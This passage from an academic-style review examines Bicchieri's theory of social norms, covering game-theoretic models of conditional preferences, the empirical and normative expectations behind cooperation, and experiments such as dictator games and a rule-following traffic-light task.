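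Bicchieri suggests that players start out optimistic because norm followers tend to assume that others are like them. But the blood donors and landlords she cites underestimated other people. If players in a laboratory did the same, many would defect from the start. The theory would be more useful if it specified when people assume that others are like them and when they underestimate others.

The collapse could also have other explanations. Bicchieri acknowledges in a footnote that a selfish player may cooperate in the early rounds to keep others cooperating, and that nobody can tell him from a norm follower until he defects. Someone with her own standard of fairness, like the woman who cleans the bathroom only if her flatmates do, would also stop when others stopped. The collapse is therefore good evidence that many people's cooperation depends on what they expect others to do, but it doesn't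 show that it also depends on what they think others consider right.

### Adding what others expect to the formula

The 2006 formula has no term for what Self believes Other thinks she ought to do. Suppose she plays two games with the same payoffs, the same *k* and the same chance that Other will cooperate. In the first game she believes he thinks she ought to cooperate, and in the second she believes he thinks she has no obligation to. The formula gives the same answer for both. Bicchieri's definition distinguishes the two games, but only by determining whether the formula applies.

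Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, present a repair that they first published in 2015. People often know several rules that might apply, such as sharing equally or maximizing the total money. In their account, a player forms a *norm-conjecture*, which assigns each action these rules recommend a probability of being the appropriate one in the present game. She uses it to predict what the others will do and to estimate what they expect to receive.

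Suppose Self has £10 to divide and thinks it equally likely that £5 or £3 is the appropriate amount to give. If she assumes Other sees the situation the same way, she will estimate that he expects £4 on average. Giving him nothing would leave him £4 short of that, and giving him £3 would leave him £1 short.

The new formula is

*U* = *m* − *k* × *d* × (1 + total shortfall).

Here *m* is Self's money, and the total shortfall is the sum of the amounts by which the other players get less than they expected. The term *d* is 1 if Self believes that every other player will follow some rule, and 0 otherwise, in which case she cares only about money. The extra 1 in the brackets represents a dislike of breaking rules even when nobody gets hurt. As printed, the formula would also subtract this amount from people who comply, but Bicchieri and Sontuoso say in a note that it is meant for violations.

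In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Self is certain that cooperating is appropriate and that Other will cooperate. Other expects 3 and gets nothing if Self defects, so defecting is worth 4 − 4*k* to her. She cooperates if her *k* is above 1/4, slightly less than the 1/3 she needed before.

The two formulas differ much more in large groups, because the 2006 formula counts only the largest loss to any one person while the new one adds up everybody's losses. Suppose that helping to dig the ditch costs each of the hundred villagers £5 in effort and benefits everyone, including the digger, by 20p. If one villager stays at home while the others dig, she is £4.80 better off and each of the other 99 loses 20p.

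Under the 2006 formula, she compares £4.80 with *k* × £0.20, so she digs only if her *k* is above 24. Under the new formula, the total shortfall is £19.80, and a *k* of about 0.23 is enough. The new formula better fits Bicchieri's claim that norm followers, unlike benevolent people, keep contributing in large anonymous groups. The 2006 formula implied the opposite unless *k* grows with the size of the group. Bicchieri does allow *k* to vary with the payoffs, but then we can predict little about what a person will do in one game from her *k* in another.

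However, the switch is too strict for the village. It turns off if Self expects even one person to ignore every rule, whereas Bicchieri's definition requires only that *enough* others comply. A villager who expects 65 people to turn up at the ditch would count as having no reason to follow the norm, even if her threshold were 40.

The new formula also represents normative expectations only indirectly. Self responds to the payoff Other predicts for himself, and Bicchieri and Sontuoso assume that Other bases this prediction on what he considers appropriate. But if Other is cynical, he may think Self ought to cooperate and yet be sure she won't. Since he expects little, her defection leaves him with only slightly less than he expected, so the formula gives her only a weak reason to cooperate, even if she knows he thinks she ought to. Bicchieri's theory needs to separate his moral opinion from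 his prediction, and the formula doesn't. According to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, nobody has yet fully combined the two kinds of expectation in a model that covers any game.

### Does a norm need to change anyone's preferences?

Gintis argues that a norm often works like a choreographer, assigning each person a part without changing what anybody wants. In his main example, traffic lights, a driver who sees green does best to go because she knows that drivers on the crossing road see red and will stop. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, an arrangement in which following your signal is the best choice as long as everyone else follows theirs.

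He also describes two people who come into conflict over a piece of territory. Suppose the territory is worth 4 and a serious injury means a loss of 6. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 6, which averages −1. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both are ready to yield, each gets 2 on average. If they can't tell their roles apart, each fights two times in three at the symmetric equilibrium and gets an average of 2/3. Suppose instead that whoever arrives first fights and the latecomer yields. If each is equally likely to arrive first, each gets an average of 2, and neither gains by departing from the rule. This norm of respecting property triples what people get on average without making them less selfish.

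Bicchieri's claim that norms transform mixed-motive games into coordination games is therefore too general, as Gintis says, although he also calls it "generally on the mark". His own approach can't use signals alone to explain cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, because a selfish player who receives the signal to cooperate gains 1 by ignoring it, whatever she expects the other player to do.

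To cover such cases, Gintis adds a "normative predisposition", a willingness to follow the norm even at some personal loss. He uses it to explain honest policing. Suppose an officer would earn a reward worth £50 for reporting a crime but would have to give up an £80 bribe. She will report it only if honesty is worth at least £30 to her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a predisposition worth at least 1 unit of payoff is enough to make a player cooperate.

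This brings Gintis close to Bicchieri, since both now rely on something other than money. But a player with the predisposition Gintis describes will follow an instruction to cooperate even if she is sure the other player will defect. To explain why cooperation collapses, he would have to make the instruction conditional, for instance an instruction to cooperate only while others do. Bicchieri makes the preference conditional instead, which seems closer to what happens when someone gets angry at being cheated and stops contributing.

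Repeated play can also explain cooperation without giving the players new preferences. Suppose two selfish players don't know how long their game will last, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A player who defects gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, she gains nothing overall by defecting. The economist Ken Binmore, whose theory Grose and Paternotte compare with Bicchieri's, thinks most of social life is like this. In his view, cooperation is already one of many possible equilibria, and a norm helps people settle on it.

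That could be true of the ditch, where the same neighbours meet every month and can see who stays at home. If so, their norm does solve a coordination problem that existed without it, contrary to what Bicchieri says. But Binmore's account has more trouble explaining cooperation in anonymous one-off games, where nobody can retaliate later. He attributes it to habits carried over from familiar situations. Bicchieri also thinks that people often follow norms by habit, so behaviour in a single unfamiliar game may not show which of them is right. If players keep cooperating after they have had time to learn that nobody can identify them, habit becomes a less plausible explanation.

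Skyrms and Zollman (2010), in *Evolutionary considerations in the framing of social norms*, develop the idea that people carry rules from one game to another. They consider the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a small offer looks irrational if we consider that game alone. Skyrms and Zollman show how such behaviour could evolve if a single norm governs several games that people don't distinguish. For example, someone who usually does well by insisting on half may do so even when it costs her the whole offer. They also show how arbitrary signals could lead people to play very differently in games with identical payoffs.

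If their models are right, a norm may not be tailored to each game, so a researcher who estimates a player's *k* from one game could mistake a general habit for a strong dislike of unfairness in that game. Bicchieri can accept this, because she defines norms for *types* of situation and thinks people decide which norm applies by comparing the present situation with ones they remember.

In *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior*, Bicchieri (2010) takes up these comments. She considers how game theory could adequately represent norms, and what models of how norms emerge should explain about the formation of normative expectations. A model of evolving behaviour can easily miss these expectations, because a population could learn that latecomers yield without anyone coming to believe that they *ought* to. To explain a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, a model would also have to include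 how that belief forms. Her own formulas don't explain this either, because they start with people who already know the rule.

### Getting to the better equilibrium

Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, considers Bicchieri's theory the most comprehensive attempt to explain norms in terms of rational choice. He applies her 2006 formula to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 4 for cooperating with one. With a *k* of 1, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Mutual cooperation is better for both players, but defecting is safer for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Here, a player needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that her partner will cooperate before she does so herself.

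So making cooperation an equilibrium doesn't ensure that people will reach it. Each player has a reason to cooperate only if she expects the other to cooperate. Knowing that they are both rational doesn't help them, because defecting is also rational if they expect defection. Lahno argues that players can escape this deadlock only if some people have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on what they expect of others. The five villagers who dig whatever happens could play this role. If everyone knows about them, the villagers with the lowest thresholds may join them, then those with slightly higher thresholds, and so on.

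Bicchieri traces people's expectations to past experience, which explains how a norm continues but not how it began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that her account doesn't show how expectations become self-fulfilling.

Lahno's main criticism is that the theory leaves out what is normative about norms. Even a "normative expectation" is only a factual belief about other people's opinions, and someone can hold it without feeling obliged. If she does feel obliged, the theory can represent this only as one more preference about outcomes. Lahno concludes that a theory of rational choice has to take the motivating force of norms from elsewhere, along with the content of each norm and the cues that bring it to mind.

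He is right that the formulas can't explain obligation, but Bicchieri doesn't need them to for most of her purposes. We can describe what someone believes her neighbours think, and predict her behaviour from that, without deciding whether the neighbours are right.

Lahno also raises a more damaging problem, which is that people with different motives can have the same *k*. One player may cooperate because she fears gossip and another because she thinks others have a fair claim on her, and both can have a *k* of 1. Only the second has a reason to keep cooperating in secret. A researcher can describe this afterwards by giving the first player a lower *k* in private, but can't predict it without knowing why she cooperated.

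## How are the conditions tested, and which expectation weighs more?

To find out why people cooperate, researchers measure people's beliefs about one another, change those beliefs, and see whether behaviour changes. Most of the experiments use the dictator game.

### Four questions

Suppose a dictator has $10 to divide. Researchers need to know four things about her.

| What they measure | What they ask | Does she earn money for an accurate answer? |
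|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | How much will you give away? | No, but she gives up real money |
| Personal normative belief | Should a dictator split the money roughly equally? | No, because nobody can check her answer |
| Empirical expectation | How many other dictators split it roughly equally? | Yes |
| Normative expectation | How many others said that a dictator should? | Yes |

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, introduced a two-step way of measuring the two normative beliefs, which Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *Experimental methods*. A participant first says whether she thinks a dictator should split the money roughly equally. She then guesses how many others said yes and earns money if she is right, which gives her a reason to guess honestly. Comparing the two sets of answers can reveal pluralistic ignorance, as in Bicchieri's example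 of the veil.

The method depends on people answering the first question honestly. Suppose 70 of 100 employees privately think it's fine to pad an expenses claim, but 40 of those 70 tell the researcher that it's wrong. An employee who expects these lies will earn the bonus by guessing that 30 called it fine, even though she believes 70 think so. The researcher will then record the wrong normative expectation. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024) tested for this problem in *Measuring norms*, and Charness and colleagues report that they found only a small effect, which could easily be chance. Their further analysis suggests that the risk is greater when participants know that others have a reason to lie.

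The wording of the question also matters. Some researchers ask what is "fair", others what people "should do" or what is "appropriate", and participants may think of a different rule in each case. A yes-or-no question about one action can miss other actions that people would accept. It can also suggest a norm where there is none, because participants have to guess what most people said even if nobody cares which action a person takes.

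Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published another widely used method in 2013. Participants read about a choice, such as how to divide money in a dictator game, and rate every available action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches the other participants' most common rating. This makes the task a coordination game. Any rating could be an equilibrium if everyone expected it, but Krupka and Weber assume that a shared norm will make one rating stand out. They left out a neutral option so that participants wouldn't all settle on it simply because it was in the middle.

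Their best-known result compares two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator has $10 and the recipient has nothing. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5 and the dictator can take money as well as give it. A dictator can end up with $6 by giving $4 in the first version or taking $1 in the second. Participants rated selfish outcomes as less appropriate when the dictator reached them by taking. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, found the same difference among 751 people in the United States with each of five versions of the questions. People's standards evidently depend on more than the final split of the money.

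Unlike a single yes-or-no question, Krupka and Weber's ratings cover every action and show how strongly people agree about each. But they don't measure empirical expectations, whether the rater agrees with the standard, or whether the rater would follow it. They are also a slightly odd measure of normative expectations, since each participant is guessing what others will say when those others are guessing too. About half of the participants who used this method in Huffman and colleagues' experiment initially misunderstood the task.

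In that experiment, ratings of how socially appropriate each action was predicted real dictators' behavior best when the raters weren't trying to match anyone. Huffman and colleagues cite another comparison, without the bully game, in which Krupka and Weber's method predicted best. So it is too early to say that one method is generally better.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a researcher measures all four things and finds that people who expect others to share are more likely to share. We should see this if people have a conditional preference for sharing, but we could also see it if they don't.

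*Diagnosing Norms* describes a mother who hits her child because other parents hit theirs and she fears what the neighbours will think. Another mother might hit her child because she is convinced it does children good. Both expect other parents to do the same, and both would give the same answers in a survey of behaviour and expectations. Only the mother who fears her neighbours would stop if those expectations changed.

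People may also infer what others will do from what they would do themselves. A dictator who has already decided to keep the money may assume that most people would do the same, in which case her decision explains her expectation.

A mathematical model in Lin (2026), *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, shows how such a correlation can arise without a conditional preference of this kind. Everyone starts with the same rough idea of the appropriate share to give, and each person combines it with a hunch of her own to form her view. She then uses that view to estimate what others consider appropriate. In the simplest version of the model, her gift falls short of this estimate by a fixed amount, because giving costs her money. Her expectations about what others will do have no effect on her choice.

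Suppose everyone's starting idea is 30 per cent, people give it the same weight as their hunches, and the cost of giving lowers each gift by 10 percentage points. The table compares two people with different hunches.

| | Generous hunch | Stingy hunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch about the appropriate share | 50% | 10% |
| Her own view, halfway between 30% and her hunch | 40% | 20% |
| What she thinks others consider appropriate, halfway between 30% and her own view | 35% | 25% |
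| What she gives | 25% | 15% |
| What she expects others to give | 22.5% | 17.5% |

The person who gives more also expects others to give more, but only because both her gift and her expectation depend on her hunch about what others consider appropriate. If someone convinced her that others would give nothing, without changing that hunch, she would still give 25 per cent.

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a belief that is necessary for a norm because it doesn't correlate with behaviour. In the village with the irrigation ditch, all 80 conditional followers believed that nearly everyone thought they ought to dig. Because they all had this normative expectation, it couldn't explain why some of them dug and others stayed at home. Yet those who dug might all have stopped if they had learned that nobody thought they ought to dig.

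Researchers can avoid both problems by giving randomly chosen groups different information about other people. If the groups then behave differently, their members' original hunches and characters can't easily explain the difference, because chance decided who heard what. Researchers still have to check that the information changed the beliefs it was meant to change and no others.

### When people don't do what they approve of

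Bicchieri and Xiao used this approach to compare the two expectations. They were interested in places with high crime or widespread corruption, where what most people do differs from what they think one ought to do. In their dictator game, they told dictators what a majority of others had done or thought a dictator ought to do. Some of this information pointed towards fairness and some towards selfishness.

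When a dictator's two expectations conflicted, her belief about how other dictators behaved predicted her own choice. Once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for that belief, by comparing dictators who shared it, a dictator's belief about what the others thought right made no significant difference.

| What the dictators believe about others | Number | How many share if only others' behaviour matters | How many share if both beliefs are needed |
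|---|---|---|---|
| Others share and think one should | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Others share but don't think one should | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Others keep the money but think one should share | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Others keep the money and don't think one should share | 40 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose dictators' choices depend only on what they expect others to do. Whatever they think others approve of, 60 per cent share if they expect others to share, and 20 per cent share if they expect others to keep the money. Of the 50 dictators who believe that others think one should share, 26 share, compared with 14 of the remaining 50. Normative expectations seem to make a large difference here, but only because dictators who think others approve of sharing usually also expect others to share.

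The last column shows what would happen if a fifth of dictators shared out of kindness and the rest shared only if they had both expectations. Dictators with conflicting expectations would share at the same low rate, whichever expectation they lacked. So if both expectations are necessary, a dictator's belief about what others do shouldn't predict her choice when the two conflict, because one is always missing.

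Bicchieri and Xiao found that people's expectations about whether others will share predict whether they share themselves. This supports Bicchieri's claim that people won't follow a rule if they think others are ignoring it, but not her claim that they also need to believe others think they ought to follow it. The result suggests that some people will share simply because others do.

One defence of the normative half is that a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, since an experiment can be too small to detect it. Another is that the dictator game may be a poor place to look for a social norm. Bicchieri has said that when she surveyed people at Carnegie Mellon University about the right division of $10, their answers clustered around two options, an equal split and the dictator keeping everything. If there is no agreed rule, people may look to what others do for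 guidance, much as they would with a fashion. But if so, experiments with the dictator game can't provide much support for her account of social norms either.

In *Norm nudging* (2023), an article on using information about others to change behaviour, Bicchieri draws a more limited conclusion from the experiment, one that her theory does predict. She holds that learning that bad behaviour is common outweighs any message that others disapprove of it.

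### When nothing contradicts the normative expectation

A normative expectation can still have an effect even if it loses to an empirical expectation when the two conflict. In *Social Norms with Private Values* (d'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2020), dictators learned only what others thought they ought to do. Each dictator had €10, and the experimenters doubled whatever she gave. This made the right amount less obvious than in the ordinary game. Giving everything produces the most money in total, giving €3 leaves the players almost equal with €7 and €6, and giving €5 means the dictator keeps half. The researchers tested several versions with 400 people online and chose this one because it produced the most disagreement about what was right.

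Before playing, dictators saw how an earlier group had answered when asked about the socially appropriate amount. The researchers had three different sets of answers to show them:

- A default set.
- A "Low Average" set, with a lower average than the default but the same amount of disagreement.
- A "High Variance" set, with the same average as the default but more disagreement.

Dictators who saw the Low Average answers gave less than those who saw the default. Those who saw the High Variance answers gave about the same on average, but their gifts varied more.

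The Low Average result is good evidence that normative information affects behaviour. Every group received the same kind of information, so being reminded of other people's opinions can't explain the difference between groups. The dictators' choices were also completely anonymous, as d'Adda and colleagues (2019) stress in *Partial Norms*, an earlier version of the paper, so the result weighs against Schram and Charness's finding that advice worked only in public. The two findings may differ because people are surer what an equal split requires in the ordinary game, and so have less need for other people's opinions.

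The High Variance result is harder to interpret without a model, so the researchers assume that people care about their own values and other people's, and give other people's less weight when those people disagree with one another. Suppose one dictator thinks it right to give €2 and another thinks €8, while others' answers average €5. If we ignore the wish to keep money, and both dictators put 80 per cent of the weight on the others' average, they will give €4.40 and €5.60. If disagreement lowers that weight to 40 per cent, they will give €3.20 and €6.80. The average is still €5, but each dictator gives an amount closer to what he or she thinks right.

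The researchers also paid participants to guess the full range of other people's values and actions, to check what dictators had inferred from the answers. A count of who said yes would not have shown the difference between a group in which everybody favours €5 and one divided between €0 and €10. The answers had the largest effect on normative expectations, but they also affected what people expected others to do and what they thought was right. So some of the fall in giving may have come from lower empirical expectations.

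People can also have an ideal that they don't expect anyone to meet. In *The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation*, Kölle and Quercia (2021) studied this using a public goods game, where each player decides how much money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. They measured behaviour and expectations separately across two studies with 243 participants. When players didn't know what others would contribute, they believed contributing everything was most appropriate but expected others to contribute only half. In this situation, their normative expectations did not predict average behaviour.

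When players did know what others had contributed, they thought it appropriate to match that amount and expected others to do so. This suggests a different reading of the first result. A player who expects others to give half and gives half herself may be following a rule she believes everyone approves of, "match what others give". If so, Kölle and Quercia found no link with normative expectations in the uncertain case because the question about the most appropriate contribution measured an ideal rather than the rule people were following. Researchers who ask what people ought to do also need to ask what they ought to do if others do less.

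### Peers change standards more than behaviour

If people's standards depend on what others do, seeing someone act selfishly might make selfishness seem more acceptable and so lead people to act more selfishly. Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo (2017), in *The importance of peers for compliance with norms of fair sharing*, tested each of these steps in an experiment with 850 participants.

Two dictators had £12 each and could each give between £0 and £4 to the same recipient, who started with nothing. The second dictator saw what the first had given before she chose. In a comparison treatment, there was no first dictator, and the recipient instead received between £0 and £4 by chance. The recipient had the same amount of money in both treatments when the second dictator chose, so the only difference was whether another person had given it. The researchers also ran a version of each treatment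 in which dictators could take money. In separate sessions, participants rated how appropriate each choice was, using Krupka and Weber's method.

Participants thought it much more acceptable to give little if the first dictator had given little. When the money came from chance, the pattern reversed, and they thought it more acceptable to give little to a recipient who already had more. The first dictator's choice affected the ratings less when dictators could take money, so the standard against taking seems to be firmer.

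Actual giving followed the ratings only when the recipient's money came from chance. In that case, dictators gave less to recipients who had more. But when another dictator had given the money, the amount had no effect on average giving. Some people gave more after seeing a generous gift, others gave less, and others didn't adjust.

Gächter and colleagues use a formula that helps explain how standards could change without much effect on behaviour:

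*U* = *π* + *γ* × *N*

Here *π* is the dictator's money, *N* is how socially appropriate her action is, and *γ* is how much she cares about acting appropriately. Suppose that giving £4 has a rating of 0.8, and that giving nothing has a rating of −0.6 after a generous gift but −0.2 after a selfish one. If she must choose between these two amounts, she gives £4 when *γ* is at least 2.9 after a generous gift, or at least 4 after a selfish one. Anyone with a *γ* below 2.9 or above 4 makes the same choice in both cases. If few people have a *γ* between those values, a real change in standards will hardly affect the average amount given.

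The experiment is evidence against the simple view that people do whatever others consider appropriate. It is a weaker test of Bicchieri's account, because one stranger's gift is little evidence of what most people do. A second dictator who sees a single selfish choice may still expect most others to share.

### Do people want to know?

People aren't given statistics about each other in ordinary life, so it matters whether they look for them. In *Words or deeds*, Xiao and Bicchieri (2012) let dictators choose, before dividing the money, whether to learn what others had done or what others thought was right. Most looked when the information was free, and they were equally likely to choose either kind. But more than 80 per cent wouldn't pay even a very small amount for it.

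This is hard to reconcile with the view that the empirical expectation matters more, since we might expect people to seek the information that would influence them most. One explanation is that people don't know what will influence them, which is also why Bicchieri distrusts their explanations of their own behaviour.

In an online discussion of the paper in 2011, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber suggested that so few dictators would pay because they may think there is no shared norm, or feel confident that they already know it. He thought people would be more willing to pay if they were wondering how much to tip in a foreign country. Hugo Mercier, another cognitive scientist, pointed out that dictators may avoid information that could make them feel they ought to give. He also asked about the wording of the offer, which was to reveal what 60 per cent of earlier dictators had done or thought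 right. A figure of 80 or 100 per cent would have been clearer evidence of a norm.

Bicchieri's reply was close to Mercier's suggestion. She suspected that paying for information feels like a commitment to act on it, whereas people feel free to ignore information they didn't pay for, and she called this a testable hypothesis. On the wording, she answered that in her and Xiao's experiments 60 per cent was typically enough to push people towards the majority. In the same discussion, which appears alongside the abstract of Xiao and Bicchieri, Sperber said that if he had to choose between knowing what people do and knowing their norms, he would rather know what they do, partly because it is easier to infer norms from practices than the reverse.

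### How one expectation leads to another

Several experiments suggest that Sperber was right. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told participants that either 20 or 80 per cent of people behaved in a certain way. Across six studies with 2,671 participants, people who heard that a behaviour was common thought others approved of it more, judged it more moral themselves and were more inclined to do it. So a message about what others do can change the empirical expectation, the normative expectation and the personal normative belief at once.

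Messages about what others approve of seem to have a narrower effect than messages about what others do. In *Norm nudging*, Bicchieri describes an experiment she ran with Eugen Dimant and Silvia Sonderegger. Participants read about a task in which people rolled a die in private and earned money if they reported a five. Participants who heard that most people hadn't lied for their own benefit inferred that most disapproved of lying, but those who heard that most people disapproved still thought a considerable number had lied.

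Bicchieri and Jinyi Kuang looked for the same pattern in 23 kinds of behaviour. They told some participants how common a behaviour was in an imaginary city and asked how many residents approved of it. They told others how many residents approved and asked how common it was. For good behaviour, the results matched those for the die. When told that most residents gave to charity, participants concluded that most approved of giving, but they didn't conclude from widespread approval that most residents gave. Bicchieri reports the opposite pattern for bad behaviour. When told that most residents approved of speeding, participants concluded that most of them sped, but they were less ready to infer approval when told that speeding was common.

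This makes sense if people remember that good behaviour usually requires some sacrifice. Someone may approve of charity and still keep her money, so her approval is weak evidence that she gives. But if she does give, she probably approves. Speeding is tempting, so a driver may speed while thinking it wrong, but one who sees nothing wrong with it has little reason to slow down.

The pattern is less certain for bad behaviour, however. Bicchieri writes that the double asymmetry holds in the large majority of cases. But *Normative inference and ethical conservatism*, by Bicchieri, Čellárová and colleagues, reports that in the same study the inference from common to approved was the weaker of the two for only about 45 per cent of the bad behaviours. For exceptions such as bribing officials to win government contracts, the two inferences didn't differ significantly. A follow-up experiment linked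 the exceptions to how much damage people thought the behaviour did to society.

Bicchieri, Čellárová and their colleagues wrote their summary as part of a plan to repeat the study in Italy. They intended to question 200 people in three waves, starting at the end of September 2025, and to test whether conservatives revise their expectations less than others when given new information. Their 2025 abstract gives no results, and none seem to have appeared since.

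These inferences make it hard to change one expectation without changing the other. Suppose one group of dictators hears that most people share and another hears that most people think one should. The first group will probably form both expectations, while the second may form only the normative one. If the first group then shares more, the empirical message was more effective, but this doesn't show that the empirical expectation matters more. Bicchieri's theory predicts the same result, because only the first group has both of the beliefs she considers necessary.

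This objection applies less to Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment, because they measured dictators' beliefs and compared people with the same empirical expectation. But dictators who heard conflicting messages may not have believed both equally. A dictator who learns that most people share, but that most say there is no need to, may reasonably wonder whether those people meant what they said. Her answer about what others think is right would then not reliably show what she believes.

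According to Lin's model, the effect of a message also depends on whether it reports what others *personally* consider appropriate or what they *think the group* considers appropriate. In the earlier example, a person's own view moved halfway from the starting idea towards her hunch, and her estimate of others' views moved only a quarter of the way. So a one-point rise in a large group's average estimate implies that their hunches are about four points higher, while a one-point rise in their average personal view implies only two. The same change in the reported number should therefore affect listeners more if it concerns what people think the group approves of. Lin also predicts a larger effect when everyone in a group knows that the others have received the message, because each person then expects the others to change their views as well. Lin doesn't test these predictions with an experiment.

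A better test of Bicchieri's definition would give dictators every combination of the two messages and measure all their beliefs afterwards. Researchers could then check whether learning that others think one should share has a larger effect on dictators who expect others to share than on those who don't. Most comparisons measure which message has the larger effect on its own, but this can't show whether people need both expectations.

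## Do some people follow rules whatever they expect of others?

In the dictator game, a dictator might share her money even though she expects other dictators to keep theirs and thinks they see nothing wrong with that. Neither her empirical nor her normative expectations could explain her choice. Bicchieri's theory allows for such a person, who may be kind or may have a moral rule about sharing. But if many people follow ordinary rules whatever they expect of others, expectations explain less of everyday conduct than the theory suggests.

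To find out how common such people are, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, gave people a rule they had little reason to care about. The experiments had 14,034 participants, mostly Americans who did small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### A rule with no point

Participants each moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with $1 and lost five cents every second until they finished. The light took 12 seconds to turn green, but the circle could go through it on red. The instructions explained that participants would earn the most by moving as fast as possible, but also stated a rule to wait for green. Those who waited typically ended up with 35 cents and those who didn't with 85 cents, on top of a fixed fee.

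Participants had none of the usual reasons to follow the rule. Their choices didn't benefit or harm anyone else, there was no penalty for going through the light, and the researchers couldn't identify them. Even so, 70 per cent waited. When participants first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by going, 58 per cent waited.

Some participants might have waited out of habit from real traffic lights. The researchers therefore tried a version with no light, in which the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, and 60 per cent complied. In a Nottingham laboratory, 60 per cent of students also complied in the traffic-light task.

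In the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, the researchers report that when they repeated the task on Mechanical Turk in 2021, only 25 per cent of 381 people waited, compared with the usual 55 to 70 per cent. They discount this result because 60 per cent of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. These are good reasons, and other samples of Americans and Swedes produced rates of 58 and 55 per cent. Still, only 32 per cent of those who said the task was new to them waited, so the usual rate may not hold for everyone who does such tasks for money.

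The high rate doesn't by itself show that people follow rules whatever they expect of others, because those who waited could have had both of Bicchieri's expectations, even about a rule as pointless as this one. When the researchers described the task to other people, 90 per cent thought that most people would consider it socially inappropriate to go through the light. Their median guess was that 60 per cent of participants would wait, which was about right. The participants did the task alone, but they weren't in the position of Bicchieri's imagined last person on earth, for whom norms no longer exist because nobody is left to hold the beliefs that sustain them.

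### Who waits when others don't?

To find out who depended on these expectations, the researchers described five situations to each of two further groups. One group of 158 people chose whether they would wait if the share of others who disapproved of going through the light fell in each of five ranges, from 0 to 20 per cent up to 81 to 100 per cent. Another group of 159 made the same choices for different shares of people who waited. One of the five situations matched what the researchers had found earlier, and each participant's choice in that situation determined her pay.

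| | Choices depending on how many others disapprove of violations | Choices depending on how many others comply |
|---|---|---|
| Complied when the share was 0–20% | 35% | 28.5% |
| Complied when the share was 81–100% | 56% | 56% |
| Complied at every level | 19% | 20% |
| Complied only above a threshold | 30% | 31% |
| Never complied | 29% | 34% |
| Chose in some other pattern | 22% | 15% |

On average, people were more willing to comply when more people disapproved of violations, and when more people complied. About three in ten complied only above a threshold, like Bicchieri's conditional followers, but about a fifth complied at every level. Gächter and colleagues take this as a sign of *intrinsic respect for rules*, a readiness to follow a rule simply because it is the rule. When they combined these results with those of a 2018 repetition, the share was 22 or 23 per cent, which they regard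 as a lower bound.

The estimate of unconditional followers could also be too high. The lowest level of expected turnout runs from 0 to 20 per cent, and in the village with the irrigation ditch, 15 conditional followers needed to expect only 15 people out of 100 to turn out. If they imagined a turnout near the top of that range, they would have complied at every level and looked unconditional.

A larger difficulty is that each participant made choices about only one expectation. Someone who heard how many people disapproved had to guess how many complied. People who read about the task tended to guess that 60 per cent comply and 90 per cent disapprove of violations. Suppose everyone makes the same guesses and keeps to them for whichever share the researcher doesn't mention. The table shows how five imaginary people would then choose.

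| What she needs to believe before she complies | If the researcher varies disapproval | If the researcher varies compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | Always complies | Always complies |
| At least half comply | Always complies | Has a threshold |
| At least half disapprove of violations | Has a threshold | Always complies |
| At least half comply and at least half disapprove | Has a threshold | Has a threshold |
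| More than 80% comply and at least half disapprove | Never complies | Has a threshold |

Suppose that, while the researcher varies disapproval, a woman assumes throughout that 60 per cent of people comply. If she needs to believe only that at least half comply, she looks unconditional. If she needs more than 80 per cent to comply, she looks as if she would never follow the rule, though she is a conditional follower in Bicchieri's sense. Some of the 29 per cent who never complied when the researchers varied disapproval may have had a similarly high threshold.

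A fifth of one group ignored disapproval and a fifth of the other ignored compliance, but the groups contained different people, so nobody knows how many people would ignore both. If the same people would ignore both, about a fifth of people may wait whatever they believe about others. If nobody would ignore both, hardly anyone waits unconditionally, but nearly two-fifths depend on one expectation and not on the other.

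Neither possibility fully fits Bicchieri's account. Someone whose compliance depends only on what others do, like a woman who cleans a shared bathroom only if her flatmates take their turns, is neither an unconditional follower nor a conditional follower in her sense. Here too, only an experiment that combined information about what others do with information about what they think people should do could show how many people need both beliefs.

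### Is the waiting rule a social norm?

Bicchieri could answer that the waiting rule isn't the kind of rule she meant. Her definition in *The Rules We Live By* applies to mixed-motive games, and waiting at the light isn't a game, since only one person's choice affects the outcome. By 2014 she no longer tied every social norm to such games. She held, for instance, that honour killing doesn't arise from a situation where everyone could gain by acting together. But she still held that anyone who breaks a social norm makes others worse off, and a participant who went through the light made nobody worse off.

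Her definition also requires only that enough people be conditional followers. She gives no figure, so it is hard to say whether three in ten would be enough. The cleaning rule is still a social norm even though five villagers dig whatever they expect of others, and it would still be one if twenty did.

These replies defend the definition, but the result is still relevant. If a fifth of people follow a pointless rule whatever others do, some people probably follow useful rules in the same way. The share could be smaller for a norm of cooperation, because someone who cooperates with a defector ends up worse off than the defector and may resent it. A participant who waited at the light lost 50 cents, but nobody took advantage of her. The share could also be larger, because a useful rule gives people another reason to comply.

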